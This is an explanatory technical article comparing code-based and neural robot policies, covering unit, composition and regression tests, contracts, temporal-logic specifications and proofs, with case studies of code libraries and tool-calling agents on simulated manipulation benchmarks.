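# Testing and formal verification of robot policies built from code functions

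## Policies, action functions, tests and proofs

A robot policy is the rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. Engineers build policies in two main ways. They can write functions such as "grasp" and "place", each of which carries out a complete piece of behavior, and add something that picks which function runs next. Or they can train a single neural network that takes in camera images and outputs motion. The choice affects how much anyone can establish about the robot before it works near people. Software engineers have long tested functions and proved facts about programs, but most of their methods need a function or program to work on.

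### One task, two policies

Suppose a robot arm receives the instruction "put the mug on the shelf". Five lines of code can carry it out:

```python
mug = locate("mug")
shelf = locate("shelf")
grasp(mug)
lift(0.30)
place(mug, shelf)
```

The two calls to `locate` find the objects in the camera image and return their positions. `grasp` moves the gripper to the mug and closes the gripper, `lift` raises the arm by 30 centimeters, and `place` carries the mug to the shelf and releases it. These three are action functions. `locate` moves nothing, but engineers can test it in the same way. The whole program is a code policy, meaning that people or language models can read and edit the code that picks the functions.

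A neural policy for the same task has no such lines. Many times a second it computes

a = π_θ(o, g)

where o is the latest camera image together with the arm's joint positions, g is the instruction, θ stands for the network's weights (often billions of numbers), and a is a small motor command. When the network is large and accepts instructions in ordinary language, roboticists call it a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Robotics*, a survey of the field, list VLAs as a model family of their own, because other language and vision models produce text or plans that further software must turn into motion. The arm under a neural policy may well reach, close, rise and release in the same order as the program. But no part of the network bears the name "grasp", and nothing marks the moment when grasping ends and lifting begins.

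In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison with a moka pot and a stove. If the instruction changes to "put it on the left burner", changing the program's target may be enough, provided the available functions can identify that burner. If the grip slips, a record of the function calls can help locate the faulty routine, whereas a neural policy leaves only its weights to inspect.

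Language models began to write robot programs of this kind in 2022. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave a code-writing model a few example commands, each followed by Python code that carries it out, and then a new command. The model wrote a new program that called the robot's perception and control functions, and if the program called a function that did not exist, the model wrote that function too. In simulated tabletop trials, 50 per task, the programs completed 80% of multi-step tasks with new instructions and new details. A language model that planned in plain words completed 64%, and CLIPort, a neural policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations, completed none. CLIPort did better on familiar tasks that required exact placement, with 97% against 89% for the programs. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that a program can use only what its perception functions can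 describe and what its control functions can do, and that nobody can tell in advance whether a generated program is correct.

### The selector and the action functions

A code policy has two layers. The selector picks the next action function and its arguments, and the action function then drives the motors until it returns. Hu and colleagues describe these layers with the options framework, a reinforcement learning formalism from 1999. In this framework, a skill consists of the set of situations in which it may start, an inner policy that issues motor commands, and a condition for stopping. A higher-level rule chooses among the skills that may start. It regains control when the skill stops, an outside event such as a detected slip interrupts it, or a time limit runs out.

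An action function can stop without succeeding. For example, a `grasp` function may stop when the fingers no longer move, which happens whether they have closed on a mug or on nothing. A separate check has to determine whether the gripper is holding the mug.

The simplest selector is a fixed program like the five lines above. It runs the calls in the order they are written and responds to a failure only where the code provides for it. If the mug slips out during `lift`, the robot still goes through the motion of placing it on the shelf. Adding `while not holding(mug): grasp(mug)` after the lift would make the robot try again, though a careful programmer would also repeat the `locate` call, since the mug has moved.

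A decision tree replaces the fixed order with nested yes-or-no questions that lead to a single call. The robot first checks whether the mug is in the gripper. If it isn't, the robot calls `grasp` if it knows the mug's position and `locate` otherwise. If the mug is in the gripper, the robot calls `place` if the mug is above shelf height and `lift` otherwise. The robot repeats these checks after every call, so if the mug slips, it goes back to `locate` and then `grasp` without special code, as long as it discards the old position. Roboticists more often use a related structure, the behavior tree, in which every branch reports success, failure or "still running". *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Iovino, Scukins and colleagues, 2020) describes the two main ways to combine branches. A sequence starts its next item only if the last one succeeded, and a fallback only if the last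 one failed. Branches at every level have the same interface, so an engineer can replace one with another.

The third kind of selector is a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, that chooses one call at a time while the robot works. SayCan, a system from 2022, scored each skill in a fixed list by how well it fitted the instruction, weighted the score by a learned estimate of whether the skill could succeed from the current state, and ran the highest-scoring one. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) contrasts this fixed list with *Code as Policies*, where the model composes programs from the functions. In the newer design in *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), the model receives the instruction, the current observation and the history so far, and returns one function name with its arguments. Such a model may notice the slipped mug in the next image and call `grasp` again,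 but there is no program text that someone could read beforehand to determine whether it will.

Either layer can be hand-written or learned. An ordinary program may call a learned skill, such as a `grasp` function that runs a trained network, and Li and colleagues describe several systems that wrap a whole VLA as one callable function. Conversely, a foundation model may choose among functions that contain only hand-written motion code. Behavior trees can also be learned, which is the subject of *A Framework for Learning Behavior Trees in Collaborative Robotic Applications* (2023). Programs written by language models are a mixed case because a network produces the text, but the robot runs ordinary code that is open to the same tests and proofs as code written by a person. For testing and proof, what each layer is at run time matters more than how it was produced.

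### Unit, composition and regression tests

A test runs software on chosen inputs and compares the result with an expected one. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a study of 247 papers on robot testing, adopts a definition that stresses the limits of testing, since the tester selects a finite set of test cases from a usually infinite domain. The study divides a test case into four parts, shown here with possible values for `grasp`: a state before the test (the gripper is open and empty, and the mug is upright 40 centimeters from the base), an input (the call `grasp(mug)`), an expected outcome (the fingers close on the mug and disturb nothing else), and a state afterwards (the mug is in the gripper and the function has reported success).

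That is a unit test, a check of one function alone. Some unit tests need no robot. `locate` can run on a stored photograph for which someone has measured the mug's true position, and it passes if its answer is within a centimeter of that position. `grasp` needs an arm or a simulator, plus a success checker, the code, model or person that decides whether a trial passes. Sohail, Mitrevski and colleagues (2021), in *Property-Based Testing in Simulation for Verifying Robot Action Execution in Tabletop Manipulation*, used three conditions to check whether a robot had picked up a cup: the cup is higher than before, it is no longer on the surface, and it is in the robot's hand. If only the third condition fails, the robot lifted the cup and then dropped it on the floor. Their software placed objects at random and checked conditions of this kind in every scene, so one written condition replaced many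 hand-picked cases.

A composition test runs several action functions together and checks the outcome of the whole task. It can fail even when every unit test passes, because each function starts from the state the previous one left. Suppose `grasp` passes its unit test while holding a mug by the rim, at a tilt, and `lift` passes its unit test with a mug that hangs straight. When run in sequence, they may swing the mug into the edge of the shelf. Neither unit test covers the hand-off, where the fault lies. Even without bad hand-offs, small failure rates compound. If `locate`, `grasp`, `lift` and `place` each succeed 95% of the time, and their failures are independent, a task that calls each once succeeds about 81% of the time.

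Sohail and colleagues ran both kinds of test on a simulated Toyota household robot. In 15 trials of the pick action alone, the robot fully succeeded only a few times, mostly because its arm knocked into the glass while reaching for it. In the full task, the robot had to drive to a table, find an object, pick it up and put it down elsewhere. None of the 15 trials of this task met every condition. The average score was 0.37 out of 1, and six trials scored zero. These results are a poor measure of the robot's ability, since many trials failed when messages between programs got lost on an overloaded laptop. They do show that the result of a composition test can depend on faults, here in communication, that belong to no single action function.

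A regression test repeats an earlier test after a change, to check whether something that worked has stopped working. If a programmer changes `grasp` so that it picks up mugs by the handle, the programmer would rerun the old tests with bowls and bottles, which have no handles. Software can rerun tests without supervision. In *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller*, Tripathi, Akbarian Bafghi and Raissi (2026) had language models write the control program for a wheeled robot, ran a full test suite on it, sent the failures back for repair, and ran the suite again, for up to 20 rounds. With GPT-4o writing the program, none of five attempts passed in the first round, and all five had passed by the fifteenth.

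Robotics research has given these methods less attention than one might expect. Of the papers that Chur and colleagues sorted, 43 dealt mainly with testing in simulation, three with unit tests, and seven with integration tests, which check whether parts work together.

### Specifications, contracts and proofs

A specification is a precise statement of what the robot must or must not do. "Put the mug on the shelf" is too imprecise to be a specification because it leaves open whether the mug may lie on its side or overhang the edge. A specification might require that the mug stand upright, at least five centimeters from the edge, with the gripper open and clear of the mug.

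A contract specifies what must hold when a function starts, called the precondition, and what must hold when it ends, called the postcondition. The contract of `grasp` could have the precondition "the gripper is empty and the mug's position is known to within a centimeter" and the postcondition "the mug is upright in the gripper". If `lift` requires the mug to be upright in the gripper, the postcondition of `grasp` satisfies the precondition of `lift`, and the tilted mug in the earlier example means that `grasp` violated its contract. Some roboticists use the word more loosely. In *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent*, Salfity, Anderson and Pryor (2026) use "contract" for a list that the robot publishes of its skills and the permitted ways to combine them. Their software validates each generated behavior tree against this list before anything runs. This check can establish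 that `grasp` exists and accepts an object, but not that the mug will be in the gripper afterwards.

Many requirements concern a whole stretch of time instead of the start or end of a function. For these, engineers use temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought to the analysis of programs in 1977. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, explain its most common form, linear temporal logic. It starts from simple facts that are true or false at each moment, joins them with "not", "and", "or" and "implies", and adds operators for time: G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". A safety rule for the mug robot might be

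G(person → ¬moving)

which reads aloud as "always, if a person is in view, the arm is not moving". The arrow stands for "implies" and the hooked sign for "not". A robot that never moves at all satisfies this rule, so a useful specification also needs a goal such as F(on_shelf), "eventually, the mug is on the shelf".

If a person steps into view while the arm is moving, the robot immediately breaks the rule above, whatever its software does next. In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024) used a rule for an outdoor robot in which the X operator gives the program one step to react: G(pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity), or "always, if a pedestrian is in view, then at the next step the robot sends no command to drive".

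In this setting, a proof is a mathematical argument that every possible run of a model satisfies a specification. The model is a simplified description of the program and its surroundings. If M is the model and φ the specification, logicians write this as M ⊨ φ. A test suite shows only that φ held on the runs that someone tried. By the usual 95% standard, twenty passes in twenty trials are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 14%, and even that figure assumes that the trials resemble the conditions the robot will meet. Software can also search deliberately for a run that breaks the specification, a method that Manganaris and colleagues call falsification. This method is good at finding faults, but a search that finds none does not guarantee that none exist.

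Proofs about all runs are feasible when the model is small. Three true-or-false facts (person in view, mug in gripper, arm moving) have eight combinations. Model checking, an exhaustive automatic search for a run that breaks the specification, can cover every combination at every step of the program. A neural policy takes images as input, and a 640 by 480 pixel color image contains 921,600 values with 256 levels each. There are too many possible inputs to enumerate, so proofs about neural networks need other methods.

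A proof is general, but it holds only relative to its model and its specification, as Li and colleagues also state for robot programs. In a proof that the mug program obeys G(person → ¬moving), for example, "person" is simply true or false. On the real robot, its value comes from a detector that may miss someone half hidden by a cupboard door. The arm then moves beside a person even though the program follows the rule. The model may also treat stopping as immediate, although a heavy arm takes time to brake. The rule also doesn't cover other hazards, such as hot coffee. Tests on the real arm exercise the real detector and brakes, but only in the situations that someone set up. The word "verified" needs care because Tripathi and colleagues apply it to a controller that has passed its test suite, whereas in formal methods it means that someone has proved the specification for the model.

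### Testing, verification and modification

Code policies and neural policies can be compared in three ways. The first is whether an engineer can test one piece of behavior by itself, and how much passing tests of separate pieces show about the complete task. An engineer can test a code policy's `grasp` function separately, but can test a neural policy only by running it from some starting scene onward.

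Second, a proof about the five-line program covers the order and conditions of its calls, but assumes that `grasp` meets its contract. If `grasp` uses a neural network internally, someone still has to supply evidence that it meets the contract, through tests or a proof about the network. A proof about a neural policy has to cover the network from the start.

The third is modification, which includes rechecking after a change. A programmer who improves `grasp` leaves the code of `place` unchanged, although `place` may now receive the mug at a new angle. An engineer who retrains a neural policy on a new kind of mug changes weights that also produce the lifting and placing, so there is no separate code for those steps that stays unchanged.

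## A manipulation library made only of code, changed under regression tests

The case for changing one function at a time assumes that the rest of the policy keeps working as before. Code-Only-as-Policy (COAP) tests this assumption on a library of about 66,000 lines. In *Embodied Turing Machines*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had coding agents, which are language models that write, run and debug programs on their own, build the library for RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark in which a two-armed robot performs 42 tasks such as stacking bowls, inserting a key and folding a shirt. The agents work only during development. During a task, the robot runs a fixed program on an ordinary processor, with no language model or other neural network, not even for vision.

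### State held in variables

The paper's title refers to Alan Turing's abstract computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. In COAP the condition of the robot and its surroundings plays the part of the tape, and the source code supplies the rules. At each step the program computes

(x′, a) = F_θ(x, o)

where o is the new observation (the instruction, three color images and the arms' joint readings), x is the state that the program has stored so far, x′ is the updated state, and a is the next stretch of motion. Here θ stands for the source code instead of a network's weights.

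The stored state has three parts. The environment state lists each object's position, size and category, how objects rest on one another, and when and how the program measured each value. The robot state holds the joint angles, gripper openings and the poses each arm can reach. The task state holds the current stage, the number of retries and anything the robot has to remember. In one task, the robot covers three colored cubes with identical cups and then uncovers them in a given color order. The program measures the cubes once, stores the color at each position in a variable, and looks up the colors after the cups hide the cubes. The program succeeded in every test trial of this task.

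The measurements also come from ordinary code. The program first masks out the pixels that the robot's own arms cover, then looks for regions that differ in color from the table. A pixel at the lower edge of such a region defines a ray from the camera, and the object presumably touches the table where that ray meets the tabletop. With the camera at c, the ray's direction d and the table at height z₀, the point is

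p = c + λd, where λ = (z₀ − c_z) / d_z

The program then places the object's known 3D shape near p, tries different positions and rotations, and keeps the combination in which the shape best overlaps the region in the image. For tasks that need millimeter accuracy, it measures again with a camera on the wrist.

During development, the coding agents compared these stored positions with the simulator's exact ones. If a trial failed because the gripper closed beside a cup, they could check whether the cup's stored position was wrong or the program had made a bad decision from a correct one.

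### The layers of the library

The library has five layers, and code in each layer calls only the layers below it. Hu and colleagues count the lines in each, along with the share of the 40 task programs that use its most widely shared module. (Two of the 42 tasks never got a working program.)

| Layer | What it holds | Lines | Programs using its most shared module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task programs | order of steps, special cases | 23,500 | 1 of 40 |
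| Object families | what an object is and how to hold it | 28,500 | 7 of 40 |
| Manipulation | grasp, carry, place, push | 5,400 | 31 of 40 |
| Perception | look, measure, confirm | 5,300 | 40 of 40 |
| Motion | joint angles, path planning, collisions | 3,300 | 40 of 40 |

Hu and colleagues report that 83% of the code a new task runs comes from the library. But only the bottom three layers, about 14,000 lines, serve most tasks. Nearly four fifths of the code is in the upper two layers, where each module serves a few tasks or just one.

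A task program specifies what should happen and leaves the details to lower layers. One call to `transfer`, which moves an object from one place to another, expands into ten stages. The library lists possible grasps, discards those that the arm cannot reach or that would cause a collision, measures the object again, approaches it and closes the gripper. It then lifts the object slightly to check the grasp's postcondition, that the object moves with the gripper. Finally, it carries the object, puts it down, lets go and checks where it ended up. Each stage returns an outcome and the measurement that supports it.

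Stages like these also make it clear where a fix belongs. For example, a bowl held by its rim kept slipping when the robot moved fast. Adding one line of code to limit the carrying speed for rim grasps stopped the robot from dropping it.

### How a change gets in

In each round of development, several agents each copy the accepted code, search the recorded state of failed runs for the variable or rule at fault, and write a change. Each modified copy, or branch, is a complete program, so many can run side by side. The agents compared eight grasps at once to decide how to pick up a mug.

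A branch first has to pass two checks that need no simulated trial. The first runs the task program on a scene described by numbers instead of images, and every stage must reach its target state. The second checks, at every waypoint of the planned motion, that the arm can reach it and that the meshes of the robot and the objects do not collide. These checks are quick, but neither can detect that a shirt will slip out of the gripper.

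The surviving branches then run in the simulator on separate sets of layouts (starting arrangements of objects). The agents debug on development layouts that they choose themselves, where they may watch videos and look up the exact position of every object. Whether a change is accepted depends only on the number of successes on a second set, the validation layouts. The benchmark's test layouts are not used during development. This separation makes it harder for a change to be accepted merely because it works on the few layouts the agent used for debugging.

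The acceptance rule is

J(θ + Δ) ≥ J(θ) + ε

where J counts the validation successes on the task that the change is meant to improve, Δ is the change, and ε is a margin of four episodes. The margin is there because repeated runs of the same program differ by one to three successes. If the current program succeeds on 30 validation layouts, a branch with 33 stays out and a branch with 34 becomes the new accepted code.

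Four episodes is a fairly narrow margin when agents try many branches, since the best of several noisy scores is likely to be partly luck. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that true gains are somewhat lower than the measured ones, because they measure each gain on the same layouts used to select the change. Their log also appears to conflict with the rule. On one new task, sweeping blocks, validation success rose to 60% at one merge but was 50% at the next, a drop that the rule as written would not allow.

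### What identical traces prove

The acceptance rule covers only one task, so COAP uses default-off parameters to protect the others. For example, one task required lifting objects diagonally, away from the wall of a basket. The agents added an argument for the lift direction to the shared grasping function and kept the old vertical lift as the default. Programs that do not set this argument should behave as before.

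The formal condition covers every task i that does not use the new argument:

B_i(θ + δ, o) = B_i(θ, o) for every o in O_test

Here δ is the extension, B_i is the execution trace of task i, and O_test is the set of fixtures (stored inputs for the unit tests). The old and new code must produce identical traces on every fixture.

A small invented example shows how little this condition guarantees by itself. Suppose a `lift` function originally contained the single line `move(UP, height)`, and a programmer extends it:

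```python
def lift(obj, height, direction=None):
    if obj.height > 0.15:
        height = height + 0.05
    if direction is None:
        direction = UP
    move(direction, height)
```

The programmer added the extra five centimeters for tall objects, which need more clearance in a diagonal lift. The fixtures contain two mugs, 8 and 10 centimeters tall. For both, a call without `direction` sends the same command as before, so the traces match and the condition holds. Another task lifts a 25-centimeter bottle beneath a shelf. Its program is unchanged and does not use the new argument, but the robot now lifts the bottle five centimeters higher and hits the shelf.

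A safer version keeps the old line on a path of its own:

```python
def lift(obj, height, direction=None):
    if direction is None:
        move(UP, height)
        return
    if obj.height > 0.15:
        height = height + 0.05
    move(direction, height)
```

A reader can now reason about every object, including those that no fixture contains. A call without `direction` reaches the old line with the old values, and nothing before that line changes anything. This short proof assumes that `move` and `UP` are the same as before and that no other part of the change alters a variable they read. The fixtures can expose a mistake in the proof, but they cannot replace it. Hu and colleagues' claim that existing tasks keep their behavior "by construction" depends on where the new code sits inside each function, which the equation over the fixtures does not capture.

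They also reran the old tasks. On the same layouts, tasks whose own code had not changed succeeded 78.4% of the time with the frozen library and 79.9% with the final version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison could detect an overall shift of about four points, so it rules out a large regression but could miss a small one or a fault that appears only in rare scenes.

Default-off parameters also delay improvements to old tasks. If an agent discovers a better way to lift and adds it as an option, the old tasks keep using the worse way until someone turns the option on for them and tests them again.

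### Results on RoboDojo

COAP succeeded in 70.24% of test trials, with 150 layouts for each task. The next-best leaderboard entry, an agent that directs a VLA, reached 31.38%, and the best VLA working alone reached 27.96%. COAP did best on tasks that depend on memory (89.9%) and precision (75.1%) and worst on long tasks (56.4%). It packed objects into a box in only 0.7% of trials and never completely organized a table, though it got about halfway on average. The two tasks without a program count as zero.

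Twelve of the tasks test generalization, and half of their layouts are randomized, with new objects, a different room and table, and up to 20 distracting items. COAP succeeded in 77.3% of trials on the standard layouts and 54.1% on the randomized ones. The code was the same on both, so the drop comes from scenes that its measurements or built-in assumptions no longer fit. In one such scene, the program mistook a dartboard for a headset.

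Because the state is explicit, Hu and colleagues could replace the positions the program measured with the simulator's exact ones. This raised its success rate from 63% to 83% of episodes. Better measurement could therefore remove at most about half of the failures in that comparison, since the program still failed in 17% of episodes with exact positions. Nobody can make this substitution inside a VLA, which has no variable that holds an object's position.

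A second analysis classified each failed test episode by the smallest change that would have prevented it. Limits of measurement accounted for 62% of failures and faulty logic for 37%. The first figure includes contact errors, such as a soft shirt sliding out of the gripper. Hu and colleagues count these as measurement problems because the program has no good description of how it is holding the cloth, but an engineer could also call them a missing skill. The logic errors included a `push` function that stopped after one push even though its own check found a cube still turned, and a fixed size threshold that filtered out a small watch.

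The run-time checks caught many failures but not all. In 34% of the validation episodes where something went wrong, the program tried another method, and about a third of these attempts completed the task. In another 42%, it stopped and reported a reason, such as an object it could not find. In 22%, it failed without reporting anything.

### How far the result carries

All of these trials took place in simulation. The perception code treats as constants the camera parameters, robot meshes, object shapes and table height that the benchmark publishes. On a real robot, someone would have to measure these and then retune the grip widths and carrying speeds. Unit tests that pass with a perfect camera model are little evidence that the code would work after someone bumps the camera.

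Each task also needs its own development. For tasks that had no program when the library was frozen, COAP reached an average validation success of 47% within 15 hours, without demonstrations. That is quick for robotics, but the early programs were fragile. Success fell from 77% in validation to 57% in the official test for making toast, and from 57% to 32% for hanging mugs. Half of the official test uses randomized layouts.

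The comparison with the leaderboard is uneven because COAP had task-specific programs and, during development, access to exact object positions, while many of its rivals are single networks. Hu and colleagues reply that agents which direct VLAs also store notes for particular tasks. A month later, *Toward Agentic Robotics* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provided a fairer comparison. Language models wrote and revised a program for each RoboDojo task on separate training layouts, and the programs could call a VLA as one of their functions. With a VLA that scores 35.0% alone, the programs reached 57.0% without any language model at test time, and 62.4% when a language model could step in after a failure. The figures are not strictly comparable, since these programs were tested on 20 layouts per task and COAP on 150. Still, the gap shrinks from 39 points to between 8 and 13 when both sides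 have task-specific code.

### Repair with and without a regression check

COAP changed its library under strict rules, but Hu and colleagues did not repeat the development without them, so evidence that the rules matter has to come from other work.

Tripathi and colleagues repair their wheeled-robot controllers without comparing each revision with its predecessor. Their test suite, written for the Python tool pytest, has three levels. Static tests check that the program has the required functions and avoids forbidden libraries. Unit tests test single functions, for instance by checking that the path planner never puts a point inside an obstacle. End-to-end tests run the controller on the map and require the robot to cover 30% of the distance to the goal within 400 steps, and to come within 20 pixels of the goal in 2,500 steps without a collision. After a failure, a language model edits the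 code once. If the tests still fail, that model adds rules to the prompt, and another model writes a new controller.

In one published run, the first controller failed three tests and came no closer than 102.5 pixels to the goal. The model then edited the code, which made the controller worse. The new version still used a forbidden library and missed the goal, came no closer than 199.9 pixels, and failed the progress test as well. The loop recovered because the next prompt contained seven new rules, including a maneuver for getting unstuck. The controller written from that prompt passed after one more edit.

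On the two-dimensional map, newer models needed fewer rounds than GPT-4o to get all their runs to pass. GPT-5.2 passed only two of its five runs on the first attempt and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only three, but both passed all five within five rounds. In Webots, a three-dimensional simulator, Claude Opus 4.5 needed at most two rounds. These results show that test reports help a model repair code. But the same tests guided the repairs and decided success, on the same map with obstacles that never move, so the results don't show how the finished controllers behave elsewhere.

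In one part of a study covering more than 470,000 trials on eight simulated benchmarks, Lai and colleagues tested the effect of the regression check alone. In each round, a language model reads reports of failed training episodes and proposes new policy code. The check accepts the revision only if it solves more training episodes than the old code and fails at most two that the old code solved. On RoboDojo, with GPT-6 Astra writing the code and 20 training episodes per task, the starting programs succeeded in 30.9% of test episodes. Success rose to 34.9% when the system kept only revisions that passed the check, but fell to 29.1% when it kept every revision.

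The model and the starting programs were the same in both conditions, so the 5.8-point difference is due to the choice of which changes to keep. If the roughly 2,200 episodes were independent and divided evenly among the three conditions, the difference would be a little over twice its standard error. The fall below the starting point is within the range of chance, so it is safer to conclude that ungated revision brought no benefit than that it did harm.

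A stricter gate, which rejected any revision that caused a new episode failure, led to lower success rates. On RoboTwin, another benchmark with two-armed robots, success after eight rounds was 81.7% with the standard gate and 72.1% with the stricter one. On ManiSkill3, which has contact-heavy tasks for a single arm, the rates were 75.4% and 72.0%. A likely reason is that episodes sometimes fail by chance, so the stricter gate rejects good revisions. However, the standard gate can accept a revision that breaks up to two episodes that used to succeed, as long as it fixes more.

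The score at the gate also predicts test performance poorly. On the kitchen benchmark RoboCasa365, the code that Lai and colleagues selected succeeded in 67.1% of training episodes but 48.5% of test episodes. The VLA alone scored about 39% on both, so the improvement shrank from about 27 points in training to 9 in the test. COAP's programs dropped much less, from 76.7% in validation to 74.9% in the test on standard layouts.

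### Testing one step at a time from a reset scene

A regression check on whole tasks cannot identify which parts of a failed program should be kept. *RegHarness* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in RATs, an existing team of language-model agents that writes a complete program for a task, runs it, and writes another complete program after a failure. The agents are prompted to keep the parts that worked, but in 86% of retries after a diagnosed failure, they changed code outside the failed step.

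RegHarness, a control system built around RATs, tests a plan one step at a time. Suppose the steps are "grasp the bowl", "lift it" and "place it on the plate", and the first has already passed. To test a draft of the lift, the system resets the simulator to the starting scene, replays the accepted grasp code, and then runs the draft. If the draft knocks the bowl off the cabinet, the next reset puts it back. The system commits a step, which means keeping its code unchanged for the rest of the plan, only if the program ran without an error, a verifier model judged that the step succeeded, and a second model that follows the whole trial proposed committing it. A fixed program applies this rule and never commits an unverified step, even when the attempts run out.

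Between trials, a coding agent revises the action functions. Each revision sits behind a switch that is off by default, as in COAP. The revision must pass unit tests and, with its switch off, match the previous version byte for byte. The researchers then decide by hand which switches to turn on, and in one round they enabled 41 of 55. Testing each switch in the off position does not show how the enabled ones work together, and 41 switches allow about two trillion on/off combinations.

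Liu and colleagues compared the two measures on 180 trials from LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that moves the objects or alters the tasks of an older benchmark. All versions used the same inexpensive language model.

| | Original retry loop | Step-by-step commits |
|---|---|---|
| Original action functions | 71 of 180 | 105 of 180 |
| Revised action functions | 135 of 180 | 158 of 180 |

Better action functions contributed more than better control over what to keep. One third of these trials started from scenes the developers had used for debugging, which favors the revised functions. On the other 120 trials, the four results were 49, 74, 88 and 104, so the order stays the same.

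RATs already had an optional mode that resets the scene and replays earlier steps, but it solved only 46 trials, fewer than the ordinary loop. This mode kept a step even after all its attempts had failed, and 46% of the steps it committed had never passed. Testing each step helped little when failed steps could still be kept. The two versions also differ in other ways, including time limits and planning rules, so the whole difference between 46 and 105 solved trials cannot be attributed to the commit rule.

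Replay also has a weakness, because it reruns the old code without restoring the exact state that the code produced the first time. In two tasks, a cabinet with an open drawer settled differently after every reset. RATs runs each program twice from the same reset scene with the same random seed, and in 76 of 741 pairs one run completed the task and the other did not. Unchanged code can therefore fail a regression test by chance, which is why COAP needs its margin and why Lai and colleagues tolerate two lost episodes.

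The most direct evidence comparing tests of single steps with tests of the whole task comes from plans in which every executed step passed. With the original functions, 54 of 141 such plans still failed the task, and with the revised functions, 22 of 147 did. In one case, the task was to pick up the tomato sauce, which was in a can, but the robot completed all eight steps with a bottle. Each step met its own goal, but they all used the wrong object. Some of the other failures may be due to a verifier passing a bad step, since the people and programs that judge robot trials also make mistakes.

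A physical scene cannot be reset in software. In tests with a Kinova robot, each step normally began with the objects where the previous step had left them, and an operator reset the scene by hand when something went wrong. Liu and colleagues recorded 28 successes in 45 trials for RegHarness and 21 for RATs, a difference too small to rule out chance.

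## A foundation model that chooses among tested functions

COAP's robot performs a task by running a program that developers finished beforehand. Engineers can also freeze only the action functions and let a foundation model choose the next one each time the last one ends. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* describes such a system, the Universal Robot-Agent Interface (URAI), whose developers call the action functions tools. One model, the programming agent, writes, runs and revises the tools before evaluation, while a person guides it in ordinary language. Another, the execution agent, uses the camera images during a task to pick one tool and its arguments, waits for the motion to end, and picks again.

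URAI's developers write the policy as

π_{θ,φ}, where φ = (L, C, P)

Here θ is the weights of the execution agent's model, which stay fixed, and φ contains everything editable. L is the set of available tools, C is their code, and P is the execution strategy, meaning the written guidance and calling conventions that the execution agent receives with its task. At each decision, the policy produces a pair (ℓ, ξ), where ℓ is a tool from L and ξ is its arguments. The code C_ℓ then drives the arm until the motion finishes or something interrupts it.

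An engineer who edits C can check the edit with unit tests, because C is ordinary code. P is prose that only the execution agent interprets, so an engineer can check a changed sentence only by running the model again. Adding a tool to L raises the same difficulty. In URAI, a fourteenth tool would appear on the list that the execution agent reads in every task, and the model might choose it over a tool that used to work. In COAP, a new option that is off by default does not affect existing task programs.

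### One pick-and-place call

In one RoboDojo task, the robot has to stack three blocks. The execution agent first asks for an observation. It receives images from the head and wrist cameras, the state of both arms, the number of simulator steps left, and an identifier for this observation. It then reads the description of the pick-and-place tool, which lists each argument with its permitted range and default value, and sends a request such as this one (the names and numbers are invented):

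```python
pick_and_place(observation="obs-12", pick=(312, 240), place=(405, 251))
```

The two number pairs are pixels in the head camera's image, one on the block to lift and one on the block beneath its destination. The software behind the tools first checks the identifier, which expires after 120 seconds or as soon as the robot moves. It refuses a call with an expired identifier, since the pixels may no longer show the same objects. Otherwise, it converts each pixel into a point q in space:

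q = R(D(u, v) K⁻¹ũ) + t

Here ũ = (u, v, 1) is the pixel, D(u, v) is the measured depth at that pixel, K describes the camera's optics, and R and t give the camera's rotation and position.

The tool plans the complete motion before the arm moves: approach, grasp, transfer, placement and retreat. The plan specifies a path p(s), where s measures progress along it, a speed v(s), the gripper's orientation, and the points at which the gripper opens or closes. The timing follows from

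dt/ds = ‖p′(s)‖ / v(s)

so a straight 30-centimeter transfer at 10 centimeters per second takes three seconds. The software checks the whole path, including the way there from the arm's current pose. If a stage fails the check, the tool reports which one and why, and the arm stays still. The execution agent can also ask for a dry run, which returns the plan without any motion.

If the plan passes, the motion runs without further model calls. The gripper releases the block only after the arm is within a set tolerance of the placement pose. The tool then returns a list of the stages it completed. This list doesn't establish that the block is on the stack, so the execution agent requests a new observation and decides what to do next.

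### What tests of the tools can settle

Engineers can test most of this call without the execution agent. They can check the pixel conversion against markers at measured positions, confirm that the software rejects expired identifiers and out-of-range arguments, and run the tool on hundreds of simulated layouts with a script choosing the pixels. The results hold for any model that later makes the same calls, because the tool's code doesn't depend on the caller. Like any tests, they can miss failures. On the physical robot, the path check covers only the robot itself and the table, so a path can pass and still knock over a bottle.

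None of these tests can determine whether the execution agent picks the right tool in a new scene. In the simulated evaluation it had 13 tools, including pour, push-button, sweep and insert. Six decisions among 13 tools allow 13⁶ = 4,826,809 sequences, not counting arguments. A single call that takes two pixels in a 640 by 480 image as arguments has about 94 billion possible pairs. By comparison, a fixed program of six calls has one sequence, and a program with three yes-or-no branches has at most eight. Most of the 4.8 million sequences are senseless, and a capable model would never produce them. But the sequences it does produce depend on its weights and the images, and testing the push-button tool provides no evidence about which sequences those will be.

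Unit tests don't ensure that agents can use a tool successfully, as shirt folding shows. The original pick-and-place tool rejected every request to grasp the shirt because it classified the shirt as a large rigid object. The programming agent revised the tool seven times, with unit tests for each version. Its changes included a pinch grip for cloth and a vertical release. The final version was then frozen, and four execution agents using it folded the shirt in only 5 of 40 simulated episodes. A person who chose the pixels through a graphical interface to the same tool succeeded in 4 of 5. In most of their failed episodes, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 aimed the first pinch at the very tip of a sleeve, where the fingers closed on nothing. Range checks don't catch this error because the chosen pixel is a valid argument.

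A human operator succeeded in 23 of 25 simulated episodes, while the models succeeded in 53%. The comparison is inexact because the operator's graphical interface also offers side views and a three-dimensional preview. Still, the tools were good enough for a person to complete nearly every task, which suggests that most of the models' failures came from their choice of tools and arguments.

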